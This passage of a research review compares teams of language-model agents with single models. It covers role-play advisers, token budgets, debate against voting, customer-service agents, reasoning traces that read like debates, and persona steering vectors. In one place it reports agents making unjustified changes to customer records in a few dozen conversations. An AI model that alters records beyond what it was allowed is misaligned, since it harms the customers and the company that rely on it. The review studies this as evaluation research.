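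In one scenario, a growing division needs investment while the company is running short of cash. The finance head warns that a large shift could alarm lenders, the technology head says the division can absorb only six percentage points for now, and the marketing head wants to move 20% to 25% of the money. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, largely adopting the marketing view, and scored 54. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron-9B moved only 6% to 7%, without addressing the marketing head's argument, and scored 68 and 61.

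Across all the scenarios, the five models scored between 66 and 81 for integrating the advisers' views. Dai and colleagues report that models that engage more with conflicting views act less boldly, but the two models with the best average scores for integration also had the two best for boldness. Each model had only one attempt per scenario, and the published overall scores don't match the published formula, so small differences mean little.

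This benchmark's scenarios give each adviser separate information and priorities, so it can't show whether the roles themselves lead to different advice. A model given a cash problem under "finance" and a sales opportunity under "marketing" can report a conflict without changing perspective. Dai and colleagues leave a version with independent adviser agents to future work.

Other studies tested how much the role itself affects a model's answers. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), three models answered questions about environmental attitudes. Playing an employee of an environmental organisation raised their stated concern and knowledge in every case, while playing a finance chief left the answers fairly close to those with no role. GPT-5.2 was the least sensitive to roles and Grok 4.1 the most. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which the role's values conflict with the values an AI assistant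 learns in training. Roles had a systematic influence, strongest for family and caring roles and weakest for technical and official ones, but most decisions followed the assistant's values even in the hardest dilemmas. Advisers with technical or official titles may therefore agree more than their titles suggest if they all run on one model and have no private information to report, whether they share a call or not.

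## One model against a team on the same workflow and the same budget

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Jiawei Xu and colleagues took teams of agents that already worked well and had one model do every agent's job in turn, in a shared conversation. They used newer models than GPT-3.5. On average, the single model did about as well as the team.

These teams are homogeneous workflows, meaning that all the agents run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. A typical agent solves a problem, reviews a solution, chooses between several solutions or formats the answer. These are jobs rather than characters, so the study tests a model's ability to switch between tasks more than its ability to keep two personalities apart.

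### When one model must match a team

In a workflow, a program decides which agent acts next. The model then writes a message based on that agent's instructions p and the history so far, h. Jiawei Xu and colleagues prove that one model taking every turn produces the same transcripts as the team, with the same probabilities, under three conditions:

- The tools always return the same result for the same input.
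- The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model always picks the most probable next word, or both set-ups use the same random numbers.

In symbols, the claim for each message is:

P(message | p, h) for one model = P(message | p, h) for the team

The proof goes through the conversation one turn at a time. Both set-ups start with the same task and give the same weights the same instructions and history, so the first message has the same probabilities in both. The histories after that message therefore have the same probabilities too, and the same reasoning applies to every later turn.

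This is close to true by definition, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents. The third condition is stricter than necessary. Two set-ups that draw from the same probabilities are equivalent even if their outputs differ, just as two fair dice have the same odds even when they land on different numbers.

The most important assumption, which the list leaves out, is that every agent sees the whole history. This is false for two bargainers who hide their target prices from each other. One model could still imitate both if the software removed the other side's secrets before each turn, but then each bargainer would in effect have a separate context.

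### What happened in practice

In the proof, each agent's instructions replace the previous agent's, but in the experiment the researchers added each new role's instructions to the end of the single model's conversation and kept everything above them. The model reviewing a solution had therefore also read the instructions for writing it. The team's agents were separate calls without memory and saw only what the workflow passed on to them. Because the proof doesn't predict the result under these conditions, the experiment is a more informative test of shared conversations against separate contexts.

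The workflows came from two programs. AFlow has a stronger model, here Claude Sonnet 4, propose changes to a workflow over 20 rounds and records which ones help. OneFlow, the researchers' own version, adds a second model call that reviews each proposal and cuts unnecessary costs, which leads to fewer agents with longer instructions. The table shows percentage scores for GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old.

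| Test | Plain prompt | AFlow: team | AFlow: one conversation | OneFlow: team | OneFlow: one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
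| DROP (questions) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The AFlow workflows roughly kept their scores on code but lost about two points each on MATH and DROP and 3.7 points on HotpotQA, where they scored below the plain prompt. The HotpotQA drop is probably real, because those scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. The OneFlow workflows did not lose points on any test.

A long history full of old instructions and drafts may make the relevant text harder for the model to use, and OneFlow's shorter workflows produce less of that history. This explanation is simpler than the idea that switching roles within a conversation always confuses the model, which should have hurt the results of both kinds of workflow. The researchers suggest summarising earlier turns when the history grows too long.

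A single model can also benefit from seeing the whole history. With Qwen-3 8B, a small downloadable model, running the AFlow workflow in one conversation instead of as a team raised its HumanEval score from 86.8% to 90.5%. The same change raised the OneFlow workflow's score from 87.0% to 87.4%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the larger gain is about six programs. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with tools, one GPT-4o mini conversation matched the teams' success rate. The 2024 finding that combining roles hurt GPT-3.5 on every test therefore doesn't apply to all workflows.

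### Cheaper on paper

A shared conversation can also save money. When a model processes text, the software can store the results and reuse them if the next call starts with the same text. In a single conversation, the model then only has to process the text added since the last turn, while separate agents process much of the same material again.

With GPT-4o mini, running the AFlow workflows on all six tests cost $6.28 with separate agents and an estimated $4.09 in one conversation. The OneFlow workflows cost $2.14 with separate agents and an estimated $1.71 in one conversation. The estimates count every token of the final conversation once, as if storage were perfect and free. Switching to the better workflow, OneFlow, saved more than merging the agents did, since OneFlow with separate agents cost about half as much as AFlow in one conversation.

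The speeds measured on Qwen-3 8B are less impressive. For AFlow, one conversation took 53.5 seconds per problem, compared with 55.0 for the team. For OneFlow, one conversation took slightly longer than the team, and throughput fell from 2.47 to 1.70 problems per second.

Jiawei Xu and colleagues also tested a kind of team that a single model can't reproduce, using AFlow to design workflows that mix GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed team never beat the better of the two single-model AFlow teams by more than half a point, and it did almost four points worse on HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers note that a well-designed mixture could do better than this automatically designed one.

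### One budget split among several agents

Many comparisons between teams and single models give the team more computation. A team that makes six calls will often beat a model that makes one, but the model might have done just as well with six calls. Tran and Kiela (2026) note in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that even Anthropic, which built a multi-agent research system in 2025, attributes much of the advantage of such systems to extra computation.

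A team uses up its token budget quickly. Suppose a system may process 4,800 tokens, counting everything it reads and writes, and the question takes 200. A single agent reads the question once and has 4,600 tokens left for one long line of reasoning.

Now suppose three agents share the same budget. Each answers the question, reads the other two answers and then answers again. The team makes six calls, so it reads the question six times. The agents write six answers, and in the second round they read six answers between them. If every answer has the same length L, then:

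6 × 200 + 6 × L + 6 × L = 4,800

This gives L = 300. The team writes only 1,800 tokens of reasoning, in six short pieces, and uses the other 3,000 for reading. With the same budget, the model could instead write nine independent 300-token answers and take a majority vote, because each answer uses 500 tokens, including the question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula for the number of independent answers that cost as much as one debate:

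number of answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model generates. In the example, r is 300/500 = 0.6, so the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 independent answers. That is about three times as many as a vote of three answers, one for each agent, would use.

Some studies count tokens differently. If the budget covers only what the agents write, the messages they read from each other don't count towards it, which favours the team.

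### Long reasoning against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require several linked facts, taken from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each team had to divide it.

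In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, agents work on them in order, and a final agent combines the results. Another team has four specialised roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic who looks for pitfalls. The other teams debate, work on separate subtasks in parallel, or answer independently and let a judge choose between the answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams.

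| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Specialised roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The teams did better than the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the best average. With a large budget, the specialised roles almost matched it, so dividing the work among them did little harm but brought no benefit.

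Debate did have an advantage for one combination of model and dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it scored higher than the single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up, for example 47.0% against 41.9% with 5,000. But a single Gemini agent tends to stop reasoning early, so it used less of its budget than a team with the same limit. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer than 300 visible tokens of reasoning on average when it worked alone, while the sequential team produced about 500. When Tran and Kiela told the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to consider different interpretations before answering, its score with the 5,000-token budget rose to 45.5%.

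The single agent and the team also made different errors. In the sequential team, Gemini 2.5 Flash considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as it did alone. This helped when the single agent had missed the right one, but it also led the team away from the question. The single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but didn't give it as its final answer.

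Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. If one agent's messages are all that the next agent sees, those messages can't contain more information about the answer than the first agent's context did:

information in the context ≥ information in the messages

A summary of a police file can't contain clues that were missing from the file. But the result doesn't guarantee that a real model will do better with the file, because a model may overlook something in a long file that it would notice in a short summary. The result also doesn't apply when the agents start with different files.

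### Debates against simple votes

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared teams with a vote over several independent answers, using results from nine published studies. The studies reported a vote result for 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the vote.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows how this happens. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for a debate between five agents and 74.7% for a vote over the five agents' first answers. The debate was more accurate than a single answer, but 3.2 percentage points less accurate than a vote without any debate.

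Across the comparisons with votes or equal budgets, teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so this average doesn't represent multi-agent research as a whole. The nine also include Tran and Kiela's study, so the audit counts some of the same evidence again.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test on Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies of the model debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right, using about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. In a control condition, agents that read messages about unrelated questions instead of each other's arguments still got 55.0% right, so the content of the debate contributed very little.

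The agents also talked each other into mistakes. After the debate, all five agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Simple arithmetic shows why discussion can do more harm to good models than to weak ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The share of right agents then changes by:

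(1 − p) × a − p × b

Suppose 30% of the wrong agents switch to the right answer (a = 0.3) and 10% of the right agents switch to a wrong one (b = 0.1). If half the agents are right at first, the share who are right rises by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. If 90% are right at first, it falls by 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, because few agents have a mistake to correct. The share stays the same if a / (a + b) of the agents are right at first, which is 75% in this example. The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

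### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for a similar break-even point in tasks where agents use tools and react to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows average success rates as percentages. In the central team, one agent hands out the work and combines the results.

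| Tasks | Single agent | Central team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | about 32 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

The two extremes differ in how well the task can be divided. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news while a second goes through its official filings and a third assesses its operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and often covers each only superficially. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the material in place and crafts the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although both were available at a glance, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

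Because its agents had to communicate, the central team took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 69 for a team of six. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own work as the team grows.

It is less clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues write that all systems used the same average number of reasoning tokens, but also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the central team, despite similar overall success rates (46.6% and 46.3%). Both statements can only be true if the successes per thousand tokens include other kinds of tokens, and by that count the central team used about three times as many. Some of the large gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

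Kim and colleagues derive a practical rule from their results: a team tends to help if the single agent succeeds in less than about 45% of tasks, and to hurt if it succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the difference for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task collection. However, the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the relation between results on the same task collection. The rule also did not hold for the central team on the command-line tasks, where the single agent's average was well below 45% but the team still did worse.

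### Agents that serve customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The customer dealt with either a single agent or a team of three agents using the same weights. One team member planned and talked to the customer, another looked up and changed records, and the third advised on company policy.

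The team shared one token budget, which Yang and Shi set at four times the 75th percentile of what the single agent wrote per conversation. They counted only the tokens that agents wrote. In the first pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so counting the tokens agents read would mostly have penalised the team for repeated prompts.

Even with this generous allowance, the team did worse than the single model in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company whose runs passed the basic technical checks, and about as well in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. Most of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens before solving the problem. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of the phone company's cases alone and 10.7% as a team.

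In two combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help. Instead, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. With no token limit, the team matched the single agent in one combination but used 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other, it was still 10 points behind.

Yang and Shi also had a single agent go through the team's cycle of planning and reviewing in one context, with the same token limit as the team. The table gives the percentage of cases solved.

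| Company and model | Ordinary single agent | One context, plan and review | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Phone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

In the phone company's cases, most of the loss came from dividing the extra planning among agents, not from the planning itself, at least for this team's setup.

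But the team had a serious design flaw. The planner was not given the descriptions of the records agent's tools, so its orders often named tools that didn't exist or described the request incorrectly. The records agent carried out exactly as written only about 25% of the orders to change a record. When Yang and Shi gave the planner the descriptions in a small test, this rose to 13 of 18 orders, but they did not repeat the main experiment. The single agent with the planning cycle already had them, so the comparison with the team partly reflects this flaw. The result also depends somewhat on which model simulates the customer. With a different one, the GPT-5 nano team beat the single agent by 10 points on the airline tasks.

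### A possible exception

Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, report that teams can produce better results per token than a single agent. They used six small downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents shared a running conversation, and some or all were instructed to be curious and ask the others questions. One of the single-agent baselines repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer, generating roughly as many tokens as the team.

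Curious teams did better than teams that asked no questions on seven of eight tasks. For instance, they produced more varied stories and assigned stereotypical roles to men and women less often, by up to 14.9 percentage points. In some versions, each agent also had a persona from a different country. This helped with stories and social questions but could hurt on tasks that need precise reasoning.

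These findings are compatible with the single agent's lead in the other studies, because the tasks differ in how much they benefit from variety. The team writes a story by joining passages from several agents, and one of the scores measures how much the content varies, so having different contributors helps. On a question with one correct answer, variety adds little once the model has found that answer.

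### Reasons for a team that don't depend on personas

Parallel work is the most convincing reason to use several agents. The agents that analysed a company needed different sources, not different personalities, and three identical agents could have divided the reading in the same way. Agents working in parallel can also finish sooner, even if they use more tokens in total. Neither benefit implies that the three parts of the analysis would have interfered with each other in one context.

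A team can also help when a model has difficulty using all of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long document, the single agent stayed ahead. A team is therefore not necessarily better at finding the relevant part of a long text, and any advantage comes from breaking the problem into smaller pieces rather than from the agents' personas.

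The case for giving agents different tools is weaker than it sounds. A company may sensibly want only one agent to have permission to change customer records. But an agent can run into trouble when it has to give orders for tools it can't see, as Yang and Shi's planner did. Kim and colleagues found that coordination overhead tends to be worse on tasks with many tools, although the best team gained 3.5 points on office work, which had the most tools. The TravelPlanner result also suggests that one model can use different tools in different roles without a separate context for each.

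Checking can be valuable, but only if it is independent. Running a program's tests gives a team information that none of its agents had, but a single agent can run the same tests. Another agent on the same weights adds less, especially if it reads the first agent's argument before forming its own view, as the debaters who agreed on wrong answers did. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, though, the central agent's review reduced the share of errors in which a system overlooked something it had already established, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for a single agent to 8.3%. Yang and Shi's policy adviser had no clear effect. Unjustified changes to customer records occurred in 55 of 1,950 conversations with the single agent and 43 with the team, a difference that could be chance. With the two GPT-5 models, the planner consulted the adviser in at most 21 of every 150 conversations.

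A checker can benefit from a fresh context even if it has the same persona as the solver. To test whether personas interfere with each other, researchers would have to keep the steps, tools, budget and what each agent sees the same, and change only whether the personas differ.

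## Several perspectives inside a single model's reasoning

The scores of teams and single models show which arrangement works better, but not how one model handles several points of view. To investigate this, some researchers have studied single calls, examining the probabilities a model gives to competing answers, the reasoning it writes and the internal activity behind both. A model can keep several tasks available at the same time, but fewer experiments show whether it can keep several characters apart.

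### Four forms of one answer

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained 80 solved sums in random order, such as "11+26 → 37" and "33+13 → quarante-six". Twenty of the answers were in numerals, and twenty each were in English, French and Spanish words. The prompt ended with an unsolved sum, "91+83 →", with no hint about which form to use.

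Llama-3 70B gave "174" a probability of 52%. It gave the correct answers in words, in three languages, 22%, 13% and 11%, which left about 2% for everything else. This resembles the earlier formula for a mixture of authors, with tasks in place of authors. Xiong and colleagues use the same formula, though they call it an over-simplification.

The mixture disappears as soon as the model starts to write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the word "one" a probability of 0.14 and the rest of "one hundred and seventy-four" a combined probability of 0.95 after that. The whole English answer then has a probability of 0.14 × 0.95 = 0.133, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word. Once the model has written "one", the other three forms no longer fit, and it continues in English. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. In 100 runs of the prompt, about 52 answers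 would be in numerals, but no single answer would complete all four tasks.

All four answers also depend on the same sum, so this prompt requires less parallel work than it seems to. Other prompts required different results. Given a line like "12@34=", the model might have to copy the first number, copy the second or add them. In each of four sets of tasks, every model typically gave a noticeable probability to at least two of the correct answers, but not always to all of them. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, in lower or upper case, the models gave the last letter almost no probability.

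Models can do this without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on prompts that each contained one task, such as copying the second of eight characters. They then gave it a prompt in which half the examples copied the second character and half copied the sixth. The model split its probability about equally between the two answers.

### How the tasks mix internally

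To see what happens inside the model, the researchers used task vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture what a model has picked up about a task from the examples in its prompt. They fed Llama-3 8B 100 prompts, each containing 60 examples of one task, recorded its internal state at the last "=" sign, and averaged the results. When they inserted this average into a prompt that had a question but no examples, the model could still perform the task.

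They then mixed the vectors of two tasks:

mixed vector = λ × (vector for copying the first number) + (1 − λ) × (vector for copying the second number)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. With the mixed vector, the model gave some probability to both answers, and changing λ shifted the balance between them. Vectors taken from prompts with mixed examples lay between the vectors of the separate tasks. But the artificial mixture gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a real mixed prompt did, so averaging vectors can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later proposed that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would explain why mixed examples produce an intermediate vector.

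These results show that a model can be ready for several tasks while it is unclear which one applies. In a dialogue, however, the name at the start of a line usually identifies the speaker, so the model has to switch completely to that character without mixing in the other.

### Reasoning that reads like a debate

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces often contain questions, objections and changes of direction. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models reason well partly because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. If so, they produce something like the panel of experts in Solo Performance Prompting within a single output, without being prompted to.

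They collected traces on 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from 2025. For comparison, they used models without this kind of training, including DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour:

- a question followed by an answer
- a shift to another viewpoint or approach
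- a conflict between viewpoints, such as "Wait, that can't be right"
- a reconciliation of conflicting views

The analysis compared traces on the same problems and adjusted for trace length. The share of traces with more than one question and answer was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. The difference was 21.3 points for shifts of viewpoint and 19.1 points for reconciliations. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were larger. R1 also showed most of these behaviours more often on harder problems.

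To measure diversity, the judge decided how many perspectives each trace contained and which passages belonged to each one. For each perspective, it filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and wrote a few words describing the perspective's expertise. Personality diversity was the spread of the questionnaire scores within a trace. Another model turned each expertise description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and expertise diversity was the average distance between those lists within a trace.

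In one chemistry trace, the judge found five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. R1's perspectives varied more than DeepSeek-V3's in expertise and in four of the five personality traits, especially in how anxious and agreeable they seemed. They varied less in conscientiousness.

### Turning up surprise

These comparisons show only correlations. R1's extra training may have changed it in other ways too, and the conversational style may be a by-product. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed a model's internal activity directly. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activity into many features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. They chose feature 30939, which is active on words such as "Oh!" when someone in a conversation expresses surprise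 or realises something.

The model then played Countdown, a number game. For example, it has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 problems without intervention. Adding the feature at a strength of 10 at every step raised this to 54.8%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to 23.8%.

Only part of this effect seems to apply to conversational features in general. The researchers tried 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 problems. The conversational ones did better by only about four percentage points.

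Adding the feature caused accuracy to improve in this model and this game, but it changed several kinds of behaviour at once, so the intervention doesn't show that debate between perspectives caused the improvement. The results suggest a different cause. Adding the feature produced about 1.1 more conflicts between viewpoints per trace and raised accuracy by 28 points, while subtracting it removed about 1.3 conflicts per trace and lowered accuracy by only 3 points. If these conflicts drove accuracy, the two changes should have had effects of similar size.

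The number of times the model checked a result against the target number fits the pattern better. It rose by 5.8 per trace when the researchers added the feature and fell by 2.3 when they subtracted it. A model that tests more combinations will solve more Countdown problems, whether or not its trace reads like a conversation. The researchers estimate that just over a fifth of the gain came through checking and three similar strategies, but this estimate is based on correlations, since they didn't vary the strategies separately from the feature.

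### Training on dialogues

Another experiment trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning traces even though neither was rewarded.

In other versions, the model was first trained on 500 solved problems, written either as dialogues between agents with different personalities or as the reasoning of a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version solved about 38% of problems and the single-voice version 28%. The gap was larger for a Llama model of similar size. After 150 steps, its dialogue version solved 40% and its single-voice version about 18%.

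This is better evidence that the format matters, because both versions used the same problems and correct answers. But the formats may have differed in more than the number of speakers. In the published dialogue example, one speaker interrupts to recalculate, while the single voice goes straight to the solution and checks it once. A third version, in which one voice makes and corrects mistakes, would have shown whether the model benefits from the personas or from seeing mistakes corrected.

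### Whose voices are they?

A trace that reads like a debate doesn't have to contain distinct personas. People who work alone also write "no, that's wrong" in their notes. The researchers tested their judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers. It also attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in those with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several people in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

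The internal evidence is also indirect. Adding the surprise feature made the model activate a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. But almost half of the 32,768 features were classified as related to expertise, including ones for programming terms and financial concepts, so a trace that tries more approaches would naturally activate more of them. The researchers measured the range over whole traces. They did not test whether an individual voice, such as the sceptical checker, had its own pattern of activity that returned each time the voice did.

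Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what a model computes, so *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which analyses 1,741 traces on a different topic, treats them as further behaviour to explain. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the traces they studied are conversations between simulated people or one mind's simulation of a conversation. Either way, R1's results make it hard to believe that changing perspective within one output generally ruins a model's reasoning.

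### What a steering vector does

A steering vector offers a more direct way to give a model a role, because it acts on the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. To make one, researchers run a model on the same questions with and without a role and record its internal state. The vector is the average difference:

steering vector = average state with the role − average state without it

They then add the vector to the model's state while it answers a new question. In *One Model, Many Minds*, the rule is:

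new state = old state + α × (length of old state / length of vector) × vector

The number α sets the strength of the push, and the fraction keeps the push proportional to the model's current activity. Real states have thousands of numbers, but suppose for simplicity that the state has only two, (3, 4), so its length is 5, and that the vector is (1, 0), with a length of 1. With α = 0.2, the new state is (3, 4) + 0.2 × 5 × (1, 0) = (4, 4).

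Researchers can add several vectors at once, but the results are less predictable. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding vectors together often makes them interfere with each other. *PERSONA* (2026) found a milder problem. A vector for nervousness also changed how careless a model seemed, but this side effect was only 18% as large as its effect on nervousness.

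Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, such as sarcasm, optimism and anger, in Qwen3-8B. Another model scored each trait from 0 to 100, first with that trait's vector alone and then with both vectors. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong and lost at most 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points. None of these 40 pairs included a trait that the model showed by default.

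This is close to the interference described in the hypothesis, because one trait can weaken when another is active. But both vectors affected the same words, so the model was playing one character with two traits. Zeng and colleagues also applied each vector at full strength, so the pairs received a larger total push than the single traits, which may explain some of the losses. Pairing a trait vector with one in an arbitrary direction would have helped to separate this effect from interference between traits.

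### A weighted sum of roles

Mixture of Roles, the system from *One Model, Many Minds*, blends roles inside a single call. It stores its steering vectors in a list called a codebook. The first seven entries start as the vectors for a mathematician, a software engineer, a data scientist, a logician, a teacher, a sceptic and a doctor. Further entries start as mixtures of these.

A small network called the router scores the entries for each question, and the few highest scores become weights that add up to 1. Suppose the system keeps two entries, and the mathematician scores 2 and the teacher 1. The weights are then e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27, so the combined vector is:

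0.73 × mathematician + 0.27 × teacher

The system adds this vector once, in the middle layer of the model and at the last token of the question. The vector initially turns the model's state by about 12 degrees, and the difference grows to more than 40 degrees by the last layer.

Training leaves the language model unchanged. First, the system picks a random codebook entry for each question and adjusts it to make the known correct answer more probable. Next, it keeps the codebook fixed and trains the router, with a penalty for always choosing the same entries. It then trains both together. Finally, the router tries several combinations of roles on the same question and learns to prefer those that lead to better answers.

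The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics and medicine. The third row shows the score for the better of two standard ways to apply a single role's vector, averaged over the seven roles.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 65.92 | 69.72 |
| Plain average of role vectors | 66.64 | 69.96 |
| One fixed role vector | 68.36 | 70.51 |
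| Mixture of Roles | 69.32 | 71.48 |
| Best team of agents | 69.28 | 72.40 |

The scores are consistent with 500 questions per test. In that case, Mixture of Roles beats the best team by one question out of 2,500 on Llama and trails it by 23 on Qwen. It uses a small fraction of the tokens that the teams use.

The results for single roles cast doubt on whether expertise explains the gains. On Llama, the seven roles' average scores ranged only from 68.0% to 68.8%. On competition mathematics, the doctor's vector scored 56.6% and the mathematician's 55.2%, compared with 52.6% for no role. The doctor's vector may help with mathematics because the role prompts describe ways of working as well as professions. The doctor's prompt tells the model to list candidate explanations and rule them out one by one. The comparison does not include a random vector of the same strength, so part of the gain may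 have little to do with roles.

### Blending roles and keeping them apart

Mixture of Roles combines several influences into one answer, but two characters in a conversation have to remain different. If a model writes both a greedy bargainer and a fair one with the vector 0.5 × greedy + 0.5 × fair, the same vector steers both, and both may end up moderately greedy. To keep them different, the system would have to apply the greedy vector to one player's lines and the fair vector to the other's, switching at every turn.

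Mixture of Roles can't switch perspectives partway through an answer in its current form, because it chooses one combination of roles per question and keeps it until the answer is complete. *One Model, Many Minds* lists this as a limitation and suggests choosing roles for each token or step of reasoning instead. The system did well on a personality test, but the test only required it to express one trait at a time.

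However, many teams exist only to produce one good answer, and for them a blend of perspectives may be enough. A medical question may call for a doctor's knowledge and a sceptic's caution, and nobody needs to know which perspective contributed which sentence.

### Directions, spaces and regions

Knowing how a model represents characters in general would help predict what happens when it plays two. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) organises the evidence around three hypotheses. Its main question is which part of an AI system, if any, we should regard as a mind, but the hypotheses also bear on whether personas interfere with each other.

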